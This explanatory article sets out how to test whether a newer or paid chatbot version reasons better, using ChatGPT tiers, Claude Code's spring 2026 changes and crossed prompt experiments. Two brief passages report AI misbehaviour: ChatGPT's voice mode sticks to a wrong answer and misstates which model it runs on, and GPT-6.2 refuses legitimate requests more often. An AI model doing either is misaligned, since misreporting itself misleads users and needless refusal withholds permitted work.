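# Testing whether a newer or paid chatbot version reasons better than the one before it

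## What the claim that a new version reasons better can mean

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Their developers replace the models often and reserve the stronger ones for subscribers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking two days later, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, which free users did not get. Companies often present a new model as better at reasoning, which roughly means working out answers it has not seen before. To check this, a tester can put the same questions to the old and new models and count the right answers. How to interpret the result depends on what else differed between the two and on which of several claims "reasons better" stands for.

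Suppose someone asks a free chatbot a puzzle that spread online in February 2026. A car needs washing and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should the owner walk or drive? The chatbot recommends walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The person then subscribes and asks again, and the paid chatbot recommends driving.

The paid model may well reason better, but its right answer could also be luck. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich gave each model the puzzle once and then ten more times, allowing only "walk" or "drive" as answers. Eleven models got it right on the single try. According to felix089's forum post *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, only five of those eleven were consistently right over ten tries, and GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. If a model that is right seven times in ten is asked twice, it will be wrong first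 and right second 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7), even though the model hasn't changed.

The owner may also have worded the question differently the second time. The distance is 100 feet in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* and 100 metres in an experiment in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), which warns that the longer distance might make the puzzle slightly easier. The paid service may have given the model more time to reason, or the model may have reproduced a published answer. A commenter in the *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* thread asked Google's search AI about a car wash question that most AI systems get wrong. The reply named the "Car Wash Test", repeated the question and explained why models fail it. According to OpenAI's *Models* page, the training data end on 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and 18 May for GPT-6 Luna,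 both more than two months after the puzzle spread.

### What answers when a chatbot answers

Large language models learn by guessing the next word. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how this can become problem-solving. Bhatia wrote out solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order, as "sentences" that give the starting board and then each move. A model that learns to guess the next symbol in these sentences is guessing the next move. The symbols are tokens, the small pieces of text that every language model reads and writes.

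A version is a named release of a model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) rather than the chat window can often choose either a snapshot, a dated copy that the provider says will not change, or an alias, a short name that the provider can point to a different snapshot without notice. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tried to find out when the alias gpt-4o had begun to point to the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The date matters to anyone comparing results because the same messages could work differently in that snapshot than in the one from May 2024, as OpenAI warned in its API reference under *Backward compatibility*, where it also advised developers to specify which snapshot they use. The company had already acknowledged in 2023, in a statement that a user quotes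 in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, that a new model may do worse on some tasks even when most of its scores have risen.

People who use the chat window have less choice, because their subscription tier decides which models and settings they can use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans began to move to GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026, while the Free and Go plans were to get a different model, GPT-6 Luna. The technology news site The Decoder remarked of an earlier split of this kind that many users assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT".

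Two other settings affect how a model answers. The system prompt contains instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the provider places before the user's message. In January 2026 OpenAI used one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational without releasing a new model. Reasoning effort, or thinking time, sets how long a model works on a question before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide lists levels from "none" to "max", with defaults that differ between models. OpenAI measures this work in reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while thinking, and one answer can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

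Asking a chatbot which model it is running does not reliably identify the model. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which a content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answered three, and kept that answer even after spelling out all four. It had also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee then explained that voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. The video was therefore not a test of GPT-6.

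Even with the snapshot and every setting fixed, a model can give different answers to the same question. At each point in its answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Each token drawn then affects all the later ones. In his experiment, for example, Jo gave one snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash puzzle twenty times, with instructions to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. Seventeen answers were right and three were wrong. The task line, whose wording was partly a matter of chance, was about getting the car to the car wash in all the right answers and about getting the person there in all the wrong ones.

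Testers prefer many questions to one, so they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Companies quote benchmark scores when they announce a model. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) counted 52 benchmarks in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's publications about their own models.

### What counts as reasoning

In tests like these, reasoning means reaching an answer through several steps, each of which depends on the one before. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models do this, describes multi-step reasoning in much the same way. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, requiring both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop to depend on the results of earlier steps. The car wash question needs only a short chain of steps, and the distance plays no part in it. The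 purpose of the trip is a clean car, so the car has to be at the car wash, so somebody has to drive it there.

Some questions test recall rather than reasoning. One widely used benchmark includes a question about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and someone who has never met the term cannot work it out from the question. Nwadike and colleagues also separate out questions that a model can answer by loose association, such as where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are ("populated areas").

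Whether a question tests recall or reasoning depends on the model's training. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to reason its way through a fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 can complete the next one as a familiar pattern. The same question can therefore test reasoning in an old version and recall in its successor. A gain from longer thinking may also come from better recall rather than better reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the words "think step-by-step" raised one model's scores on two sets of factual recall questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points. The same words did not improve the tested models' scores on a mathematics benchmark.

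A change in answer format can also look like better reasoning. Jo's first scoring program searched each answer for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed any answer that discussed both as ambiguous. Every set of instructions scored 0%. After he rewrote the program to look for a recommendation, the scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Under the first program, a new version that merely switched to one-word answers would have seemed to reason much better.

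Tools raise a similar difficulty. If a chatbot counts the letters in "seventeen" by running a short program, the program did the counting. Choosing to write the program may itself take reasoning, so the line between the model's reasoning and the tool's work is partly a matter of convention. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats tool use as an external addition to a model's reasoning. A comparison at least has to give both versions the same tools.

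Nwadike and colleagues argue that right answers alone are weak evidence of reasoning, and that testers should also grade the intermediate steps a model writes down. This would help if the written steps accurately recorded the model's reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* lists whether they do as an open question, and notes that models can also carry out several steps internally without writing them down. OpenAI's API also does not return the reasoning text. People outside the companies mostly have to judge by answers, so the choice of questions matters a great deal.

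### Four claims of rising strength

The claim that a new version reasons better can have any of four meanings, and testing each one requires a control that the previous meaning does not.

| Claim | Control it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The product, as users get it, gives more right answers | The same questions in the same words, with several tries each, through the ordinary app |
| 2. The model gives more right answers under equal instructions and equal thinking time | Fixed snapshots, one system prompt for both, matched reasoning tokens |
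| 3. The gain lies in reasoning and not in recall, format or tools | Unpublished questions that take several steps, no tools, grading that ignores layout |
| 4. The gain carries over to questions of another kind | A second, different set of questions, chosen before anyone has seen results |

Someone deciding whether to pay needs only the claim about the product, which can be true even when the model has not changed. In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro to its Pro and Team subscribers and reported that it beat o3 in mathematics, science and coding, and that expert reviewers preferred it in every category tested. According to OpenAI, o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 but spent longer reasoning.

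Instructions can have as large an effect. With no system prompt, the snapshot in Jo's experiment got the car wash puzzle right in none of 20 tries, but with his fullest set of instructions, which also supplied facts about the car and its owner, it was right in all 20. Instructions that work on their own can also fail inside a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the same four-part reasoning instructions produced 100 right answers out of 100 on their own, but none out of 20 inside one longer system prompt and six out of 20 inside another. Both results come from a single puzzle, so the size of the effect may be unusual. They still show that a gain can't be credited to a model when its instructions changed at the same time.

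Even under equal test conditions, a higher score does not show what kind of ability improved. On 27 of the 52 benchmarks that Deveci and Ataman collected, at least one company's models had reached 80%, yet scores often fell when a new, harder benchmark appeared. They suggest that the new questions may have been harder or that the old ones may have been in the models' training data, but the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

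More detailed grading can help distinguish better reasoning from a change of manner. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions modelled on the car wash puzzle, each with a hidden obstacle that makes the task impossible and some numbers that invite a calculation. They recorded whether a model missed the obstacle or noticed it but still went along with the request. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the trap in 44.5% of questions and its successor, Opus 4.7, in 54.8%. The share of answers that never mentioned the obstacle fell from 41.1% to 31.1%, while the share that noticed it and complied hardly changed (13.2% and 13.5%). The improvement therefore came from noticing the obstacle more often, rather than from objecting more readily after noticing it. This suggests a gain in reasoning more than a change of manner, although longer thinking could produce the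 same pattern.

The same data give reason for caution about whether a gain carries over. Wu and colleagues sorted their questions by type of obstacle. The table shows how many percentage points each new version gained over its predecessor.

| Type of obstacle | Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool lacks something the task needs | +3.1 | +15.9 |
| The surroundings prevent the action | +7.9 | +6.1 |
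| The order of events or the human body rules it out | +13.7 | +1.0 |
| A rule or institution would not accept it | +12.0 | +1.0 |
| All questions | +10.3 | +4.3 |

A tester who used only questions about unsuitable tools would have reported a large advance for GPT-5.5 and a small one for Opus 4.7. With questions about timing and the body, the tester would have reported the larger advance for Opus 4.7. These are all one family of trick questions, and Wu and colleagues selected them because a strong model had failed them, so the scores don't measure how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

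There is more evidence that gains carry over between whole benchmarks. Deveci and Ataman found that a model that improved on one benchmark generally improved on others of the same reasoning type, though by differing amounts. Gains carry over less dependably between subjects. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two small open models, Llama 3 and its update Llama 3.1, on 2,000 exam questions, with ten tries at each. The update scored 1.6 points higher overall and improved in economics, law and psychology, but it got worse in physics.

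## What differs between a free tier, a paid tier and an updated model

Anyone can download Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so a tester who compares them knows exactly which model gave each answer. A tester who uses ChatGPT knows less, because the name on the screen covers a model and several other parts, and OpenAI can change most of them without changing the name. All these parts can differ at once between a free account and a paid one, or between May and September on the same account.

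The table lists the parts, each with a case that OpenAI describes in its release notes or help pages.

| Part of the product | Case from ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for chat and kept the name |
| System prompt | In May 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions to make it use the image generator more reliably |
| Default thinking time | In January 2026 OpenAI shortened it for GPT-5.2 Thinking |
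| Routing, the choice of a model for each message | In September 2026 OpenAI stopped moving Plus and Pro users automatically from Instant to Thinking |
| Fallback, the model that answers once a user has reached a limit | In July 2026 GPT-5.5 Instant Mini replaced GPT-5.3 Instant Mini |
| Context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once | In June 2026 it was 16,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 Instant on the Free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro |
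| Tools | In May 2026 GPT-5.5 lost canvas, a panel for editing text and code |
| Memory and custom instructions | In July 2026 the limit on custom instructions rose from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for Plus, Pro and workplace plans |
| Serving software, which runs the model on the company's computers | In September 2026 OpenAI began to offer a faster service for GPT-6 Astra on a $500-a-month plan |

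Several of these differences can raise a score even if the model reasons no better. Suppose a question depends on one clause in a 30-page contract of roughly 20,000 tokens. Under the June 2026 limits, the contract would have fit in the Plus context window but not the Free one. The paid account could then have answered correctly simply because the clause was in its context window.

A product can also change in ways that don't fit neatly into any of these rows. On 16 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro, a subscriber option for hard questions, so that several copies of the AI could work on different parts of a task in parallel. OpenAI kept the name, so GPT-6 Pro scores from the first and last weeks of that month are for different products.

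### Automatic switching and fallback models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the model the default for everyone who logged in and described it as "a single auto-switching system". A program called a router examined each message and chose between a fast model and one that reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes a similar arrangement in June 2026. A user who selected Instant got quick answers to most questions, but ChatGPT could pass a harder one to Thinking. Subscribers could also turn the switching off or select Thinking themselves.

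When a router chooses the model, the score depends partly on how often it picks the stronger one. Suppose Instant gets half of a set of questions right and Thinking gets 90% right, whichever questions each receives. If the router sends a fifth of the questions to Thinking, ChatGPT scores 58%. If OpenAI adjusts the router to send half, the score rises to 70%, although neither model has changed.

When Instant passed a question to Thinking and the reasoning was brief, ChatGPT sometimes showed no sign of the switch. OpenAI warns on a help page that automatic reasoning can use up a user's reasoning allowance while Instant remains selected. A tester who recorded every answer as "Instant" could therefore have included some answers from Thinking.

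OpenAI withdrew automatic switching for free users in December 2025 and for Plus and Pro users on 14 September 2026. Between those dates, a subscriber who left the selector on Instant could still get reasoning on a hard question without asking for it, which may explain some of the advantage of a paid account in that period. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety purposes. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI was sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to a model it considered better at handling them. A reasoning test can leave out such subjects with little loss.

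Fallback is more predictable, because it depends on how many messages the user has sent. Under the rules of June 2026, Plus and Go users could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which a smaller "mini" model answered until the limit reset. If a Plus user asks 50 questions four times each within three hours, the first 160 messages go to the full model and the last 40 to the mini. If the full model is right 90% of the time and the mini 60%, the score will be 84%. If the user also asks each question four times before moving on, the whole loss will fall on the last ten questions. If those are the geometry questions, the model will seem bad at geometry.

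The model menu did not list the mini models, and its labels could mean different things on different plans. In March 2026, a free user who chose "Thinking" got GPT-5.4 mini. A subscriber who chose GPT-5.4 Thinking got the full model until reaching the limit, and then GPT-5.4 mini as well. Someone comparing "ChatGPT with Thinking" on a free and a paid account could therefore have found a large gap before the paid account reached its limit and none afterward.

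### ChatGPT's plans from August to December 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the default model was GPT-5.5 Instant on every plan. On 6 August the defaults began to differ by plan, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Free and Go users were to get GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats and a Think button for harder questions. Plus and Pro users got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol and a slider to set how much reasoning it did. Luna is the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family and the only one that free accounts could use in chat, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). The Decoder described the change for free users as more chats but a weaker model.

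The update made it easier for paid subscribers to compare quick answers with longer reasoning, because the same model now produced both. Moving the slider changed the thinking time but not the model. Before the update, Instant and Thinking were separate choices with different styles of answering.

OpenAI also used the name GPT-5.6 Sol for two models. It had tuned the new one for everyday conversation and offered it only in ordinary chat. A different version continued to run in Work, ChatGPT's agent for long tasks, and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Free users had a larger model in Codex than in chat, since OpenAI gave them GPT-5.6 Terra there, the middle model of the family. Two people who report opposite results from free ChatGPT on the same problem may both be right, because they may have used different models.

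In October the GPT-6 models replaced these in chat, with Luna again for the free plans and Sol for the paid ones. In mid-November OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, for use in Work, Codex and the API (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). About a week later it added a conversational version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary chat for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts, but gave no date for Free and Go (Schock, 2026, *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*). So in early December 2026, free users have a smaller and older model than users on those four plans. The table shows the chat line-up. The thinking levels for GPT-6 come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and the Pro entry follows OpenAI's description from the autumn.

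| Plan | Newest model in chat | Options for more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | GPT-6 Luna | Think button |
| Plus | GPT-6.2 (chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol) | Medium, High, Extra High |
| Pro | GPT-6.2, and GPT-6 Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra | Medium, High, Extra High, Pro |
| Business, Enterprise | GPT-6.2, and GPT-6 Pro on some plans | Depend on plan and workspace settings |

"The paid version reasons better" can refer to a larger model, a newer generation, a longer thinking time or a separate model that only some paid plans offer in chat. Users who choose the same preset can also get different models and thinking levels. In late October, a default preset in Work ran GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium thinking for some Plus and Pro users and GPT-6.1 Sol at Light for others.

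### Comparisons of the plans

In its August announcement, OpenAI compared its new free model, Luna, and its new paid model, Sol, with the same predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant. On questions about finance, medicine and law that required factual detail, responses with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol.

Someone who moved from a free account to Plus that week would have seen errors fall by about two thirds, but most of that fall would have come without paying. The subscription itself accounted for the drop from 38 to 32, or about 16%.

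Even that figure is uncertain, because the announcement doesn't give the number of questions or the thinking levels. If there were 500 questions and GPT-5.5 Instant made errors on 100 of them, the difference between Luna and Sol would be six responses, which chance could easily produce. With 50,000 questions, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The test also counted factual errors, which a model can reduce by searching better or including less detail, so it is weak evidence about reasoning. Much of the change was in manner, as OpenAI's own example of the update shows. Asked whether a cyclist would get soaked on the way to the beach, both GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol answered that the rider would probably stay dry. OpenAI called Sol's reply stronger because it was more focused.

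The older example of o3-pro shows why the choice of baseline matters. It used the same underlying model as o3 but spent longer reasoning. In OpenAI's benchmark chart, o3-pro beat o3 at medium effort, but that result doesn't show how large the advantage would have been over o3 at a higher setting. OpenAI also applied a stricter test, in which a model had to answer a question correctly in all four attempts. This suits a product sold on reliability, because it magnifies small differences. If each attempt is independent, a model that is right 90% of the time passes 66% of such tests, while one that is right 95% of the time passes 81%.

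A comparison between two successive paid models can also be skewed by the choice of questions. Schock reports from OpenAI's system card, the company's account of a model's tests, that GPT-6.2 invented facts much less often than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had earlier reported factual errors. The two had similar error rates on other factual questions and on hard medical, legal and financial ones. The first result may partly reflect how OpenAI chose the questions. If users had complained about GPT-6 Sol's answers, that model had already failed every question in the set at least once, and almost any other model would look good on it. The similar error rates on the other questions are better evidence of what a subscriber would notice. GPT-6.2 also refused legitimate requests slightly more often, which would lower its score in any test that counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

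Early reviewers may have tested a different version of a model from the one released to the public. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that testers found the new models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before completing tasks and gave confusing replies, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believed that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, they reviewed a version that the public never received under that name. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, and it also acknowledged that the user experience still needed work, so the complaints can't be dismissed. Reviewers who had recorded the date and model identifier of each answer could at least have repeated the failed tasks after the launch.

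### Testing from an ordinary account

A person with a free account and a paid one can run a reasonable test by hand, but must first decide which setting to use. The Decoder observed that users largely ignored ChatGPT's model selector, so a test of what subscribers normally get should leave the settings at their defaults. A test of the best answers a plan can give should use the highest thinking level on each account. The two tests may well have different winners, and running the free account at its default and the paid one at its maximum is misleading if the report doesn't mention it.

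Testing with two accounts is better than testing one account before and after an upgrade, because both plans can answer on the same day. Since 30 October 2026, the ChatGPT phone apps have let users stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them. Each account keeps its own memory and settings, so the tester has to check both accounts. An account used for two years may hold a lot of information about its owner, while a new one holds none. Memory gives the model material from earlier chats, so if the owner once corrected ChatGPT on the car wash puzzle, it may answer correctly because of that correction.

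Temporary chats avoid most of this. By default they use no memory, custom instructions or plugins, and they create no new memories. The tester has to leave personalisation off when starting the chat, because the choice can't be changed later. OpenAI's system prompt still applies, and setting the preferred tone and style to the default on both accounts is safest. Temporary chats are not always available. They didn't work with o3-pro when it came out, so a tester would have had to turn off memory and custom instructions in the settings.

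Each question needs a new chat, even when memory is off, because the model's input includes the earlier messages in a conversation. A hint or mistake in one answer can therefore affect later ones. Reopening an old chat is worse, because if OpenAI has retired the model, the conversation continues on a newer one. The tester should also send one question at a time, because ChatGPT turns any pasted text over 10,000 characters into an attachment, which the model may handle differently from a message.

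Search and other tools should be equal on both sides. To test reasoning, the tester can add the same sentence to every question, asking for an answer without search or tools, and exclude any reply that used them anyway. To test the product, the tester can let both accounts use whatever tools they normally have, and should record when they use them.

Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking and add to the answer later. A tester who copies the first paragraph as soon as it appears may record a guess that the model then corrects.

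For each answer, the tester should record the date and time, the plan, the model and thinking level shown on the screen, the device, any sign of search or tool use, and the full text. The device matters because settings don't always carry over from one device to another. In June 2026, ChatGPT's control for thinking time existed only on the web, and a choice made there did not apply in the phone app. The web version saved the choice for later questions, so a tester who had raised the level for one hard problem could unknowingly run the rest of the test at that level.

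Under the June rules, a Go user could send ten messages to Thinking every five hours, so 50 questions would have taken at least 20 hours even with one try each. It is better to check the current limits before testing and plan batches that stay below them, because a smaller model may answer some of the questions once a limit is reached.

The order of the accounts should be random, for example by tossing a coin before each question to decide which account gets it first. If the tester puts all the questions to the free account in the morning and to the paid one in the evening, any change during the day will look like a difference between the plans. On 7 October 2026 the paid plans began to receive GPT-6, while Free and Go were to follow a day later. A comparison on that day might have set GPT-6 Sol against GPT-5.6 Luna, and the gap between generations would have looked like a benefit of paying.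 TestingCatalog reported a similar delay for free users when GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. OpenAI also releases many updates gradually, so even two Plus accounts can differ for a few days. Random order spreads slow changes over both plans, but it can't repair a test in which one plan has moved to a new model and the other hasn't. It's therefore best not to test in the week of a release unless the tester wants to study the release itself.

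The tester has to copy and paste by hand, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid automatic extraction of data from ChatGPT. Asking 100 questions five times each on two accounts takes 1,000 messages, which is almost 17 hours of work at one message a minute.

### Testing through the API

The API removes most of these obstacles. A program can send thousands of questions, and the tester writes the system prompt, chooses the model and sets the reasoning effort. The model has no memory of earlier chats unless the tester supplies one, and no ChatGPT usage limit switches the tester to a smaller model. Where OpenAI offers a dated snapshot, the tester can repeat the experiment later on the same model. The API is therefore the right place to test whether one model gives more right answers than another under equal conditions. It also offers some older models that are no longer in the app, such as GPT-4o,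 which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 without changing the API.

An API test doesn't measure the product that a subscriber pays for, because ChatGPT adds its own instructions and tools and may not use the same model. GPT-6.2 Sol appeared in the API in November, and chat users received a version adapted for conversation about a week later. An API score for GPT-6.2 Sol is therefore only indirect evidence about GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT. Changes may also reach the API and ChatGPT at different times, or reach only one of them. The May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant applied to both, but the new fallback model that OpenAI introduced in July affected only ChatGPT.

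Running the same questions in the app and the API can help explain a gap between tiers. Suppose the paid account beats the free one by 15 points in the app, but the corresponding models differ by only five points in the API at equal reasoning effort. The other ten points probably come from something the app adds, such as longer thinking on the paid plan, or from the chat version's extra training. A tester can look for the cause by adding one element at a time to the API test, starting with thinking time.

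## Separating the model's effect from the effect of changed instructions

Adding one element at a time shows that element's effect only if everything else stays the same. People often change the model and the instructions together. A company may rewrite its system prompt for a release, or a user may tidy up an old prompt after upgrading. A better score then doesn't show which change helped, and one change may even have lowered the score while the other raised it by more.

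### The crossed test

A crossed test runs every version with every set of instructions, so two versions and two sets of instructions require four runs over the same questions. The scores below are invented.

| | Old instructions | New instructions | Gain from the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 66% | 6 |
| New model | 64% | 72% | 8 |
| Gain from the model | 4 | 6 | |

A tester who changed the model and the instructions at the same time would see only the 60% and 72% scores, and might credit the new model with the whole 12-point gain. With all four scores, the tester can estimate each effect separately. The new model raised the score by 4 points with one set of instructions and 6 with the other, an average of 5. The new instructions raised it by 6 points with one model and 8 with the other, an average of 7.

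The new model also gains 2 points more from the new instructions than the old model does. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the averages divide it equally between the two causes. Replacing the model first adds 4 points, and changing the instructions then adds 8. In the opposite order, each change adds 6. Since the share of the gain credited to each cause depends partly on the convention of dividing the interaction equally, it is best to publish all four scores.

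Averaging scores across prompts can mislead when the gap between models depends heavily on the prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models with five ways of prompting. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81.1% with the standard prompt and 90.7% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84.0% and 83.1% with the same two prompts. GPT-4o's average lead was about 2 points, although it was 2.9 points behind with the standard prompt and 7.6 points ahead with the step-by-step one.

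An interaction is also harder to measure than an average effect. If chance affects the four scores independently and equally, the interaction's margin of error is twice that of the version's average effect. The 2 points in the invented table could easily be noise in a test of a few hundred questions. Each further factor with two settings doubles the number of runs, so testing two versions, two prompts and two levels of reasoning effort takes eight runs.

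### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, consists of a Claude model and software that supplies the system prompt, sets the reasoning effort and manages the conversation. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in that software. The API was unaffected, and Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, concluded that the models themselves had not caused the problem.

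The first change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes took so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

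The second was a bug in how the software handled earlier reasoning. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so that the model can later see why it made each edit. On 26 March Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that they would resume faster. The software should have done this once per session, but it repeated the deletion at every turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning. Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

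The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause and released a fix on 10 April. It described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recent ones. A test that opened a new session for every question would have missed the bug, which affected much of his work.

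The third change was a line Anthropic added to the system prompt because Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write at greater length than Opus 4.6. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss, but during the investigation Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both models. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

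The table shows what these dates meant for someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and left the settings alone.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Bug deleting earlier reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 3 March | High | No | No |
| 4 to 25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | High | No | No |
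| 16 to 19 April | High | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | No | No |

The product changed six times in under seven weeks, even for a user who kept choosing the same model. A programmer who tried Opus 4.6 at the end of March and Opus 4.7 on 17 April would have compared versions that also differed in effort, the bug and the length limit. Even comparing Opus 4.6 on 15 April with Opus 4.7 on 17 April would have mixed the effect of the new version with that of the new instruction, and probably made Opus 4.7 look slightly worse than it was. Testing both versions on 17 April would have avoided this, at least on tasks like those in the evaluation, where both lost the same 3%. The default settings could still have skewed the result, because by 23 April Claude Code ran Opus 4.7 at "xhigh" effort and Opus 4.6 at "high".

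Anthropic doesn't say how large the evaluation that showed the drop was, or whether 3% means percentage points. A company that runs many evaluations will see some drops by chance, though the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

Evidence from users helped to establish that something was wrong but could not separate the causes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. Either the lower effort or the deleted reasoning could produce that pattern, and both were in effect at the same time for 12 days. InfoQ also describes a user who wrote a script to counteract the brevity instructions and got better output, and treats this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. The script targeted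 five failures at once, so the improvement is weak evidence about the length limit's effect.

### Removing instructions one line at a time

Anthropic found the effect of the length limit by ablation. The tester runs the questions with the full system prompt, then runs them again without one line, keeping the model and settings the same. The difference in score is the estimated effect of that line. The tester then puts the line back and removes the next one. A prompt of 40 lines takes 41 runs for each version.

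The method can miss lines that have the same effect. If two lines both ask for short answers, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would. Keeping the rest of the prompt in place also matters. Anthropic reported that the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so a tester who added it to an empty prompt might have found no effect.

False alarms are common when there are many lines. Testing forty lines on ten evaluations gives 400 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 20 would look significant even if no line had any effect. A tester should therefore check each suspicious line again on new questions. Using too few evaluations can hide a real effect, as it did before 16 April.

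Testers have to repeat the removals for each version, because a line can help one version and harm another. After the incident, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and would apply instructions written for one model only to that model. People outside the company can't normally edit a chatbot's hidden prompt line by line, but Claude Code has an option to replace the whole prompt.

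### Two versions of Claude as reviewers

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) used that option in a crossed test of Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5. The models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, before the conference had decided which to accept. They ended each review with a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted how many papers received a 3 or a 4. In one sentence of the standard prompt, Guo reminded the model that most submissions are not accepted and told it not to inflate or deflate its scores. Guo then removed that sentence, replaced it with an explicit acceptance rate of 30%, or kept it and replaced Claude Code's own system prompt with a single line.

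| Instructions | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 | Gap on papers both reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 12% | 68 points |
| Without the reminder | 95% | 21% | 74 points |
| With a stated 30% acceptance rate | 92% | 12% | 79 points |
| With a one-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | 43 points |

The newer version was far harsher under all four sets of instructions. The test covered only 22 to 24 papers per version, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because only one paper per version crossed the line between 2 and 3 when Guo repeated the standard test. Of 183 randomly chosen submissions, Opus 4.6 favoured 62% and Opus 5.5 10%. Two versions of Google's Gemini differed by 71 points with the reminder and by 63 without it.

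Someone who changed the instructions along with the version could have reported almost any large difference between the two versions. Opus 4.6 with the one-line system prompt and Opus 5.5 without the reminder differ by 36 points (57% and 21%). Opus 4.6 without the reminder and Opus 5.5 with the standard prompt differ by 83 points (95% and 12%).

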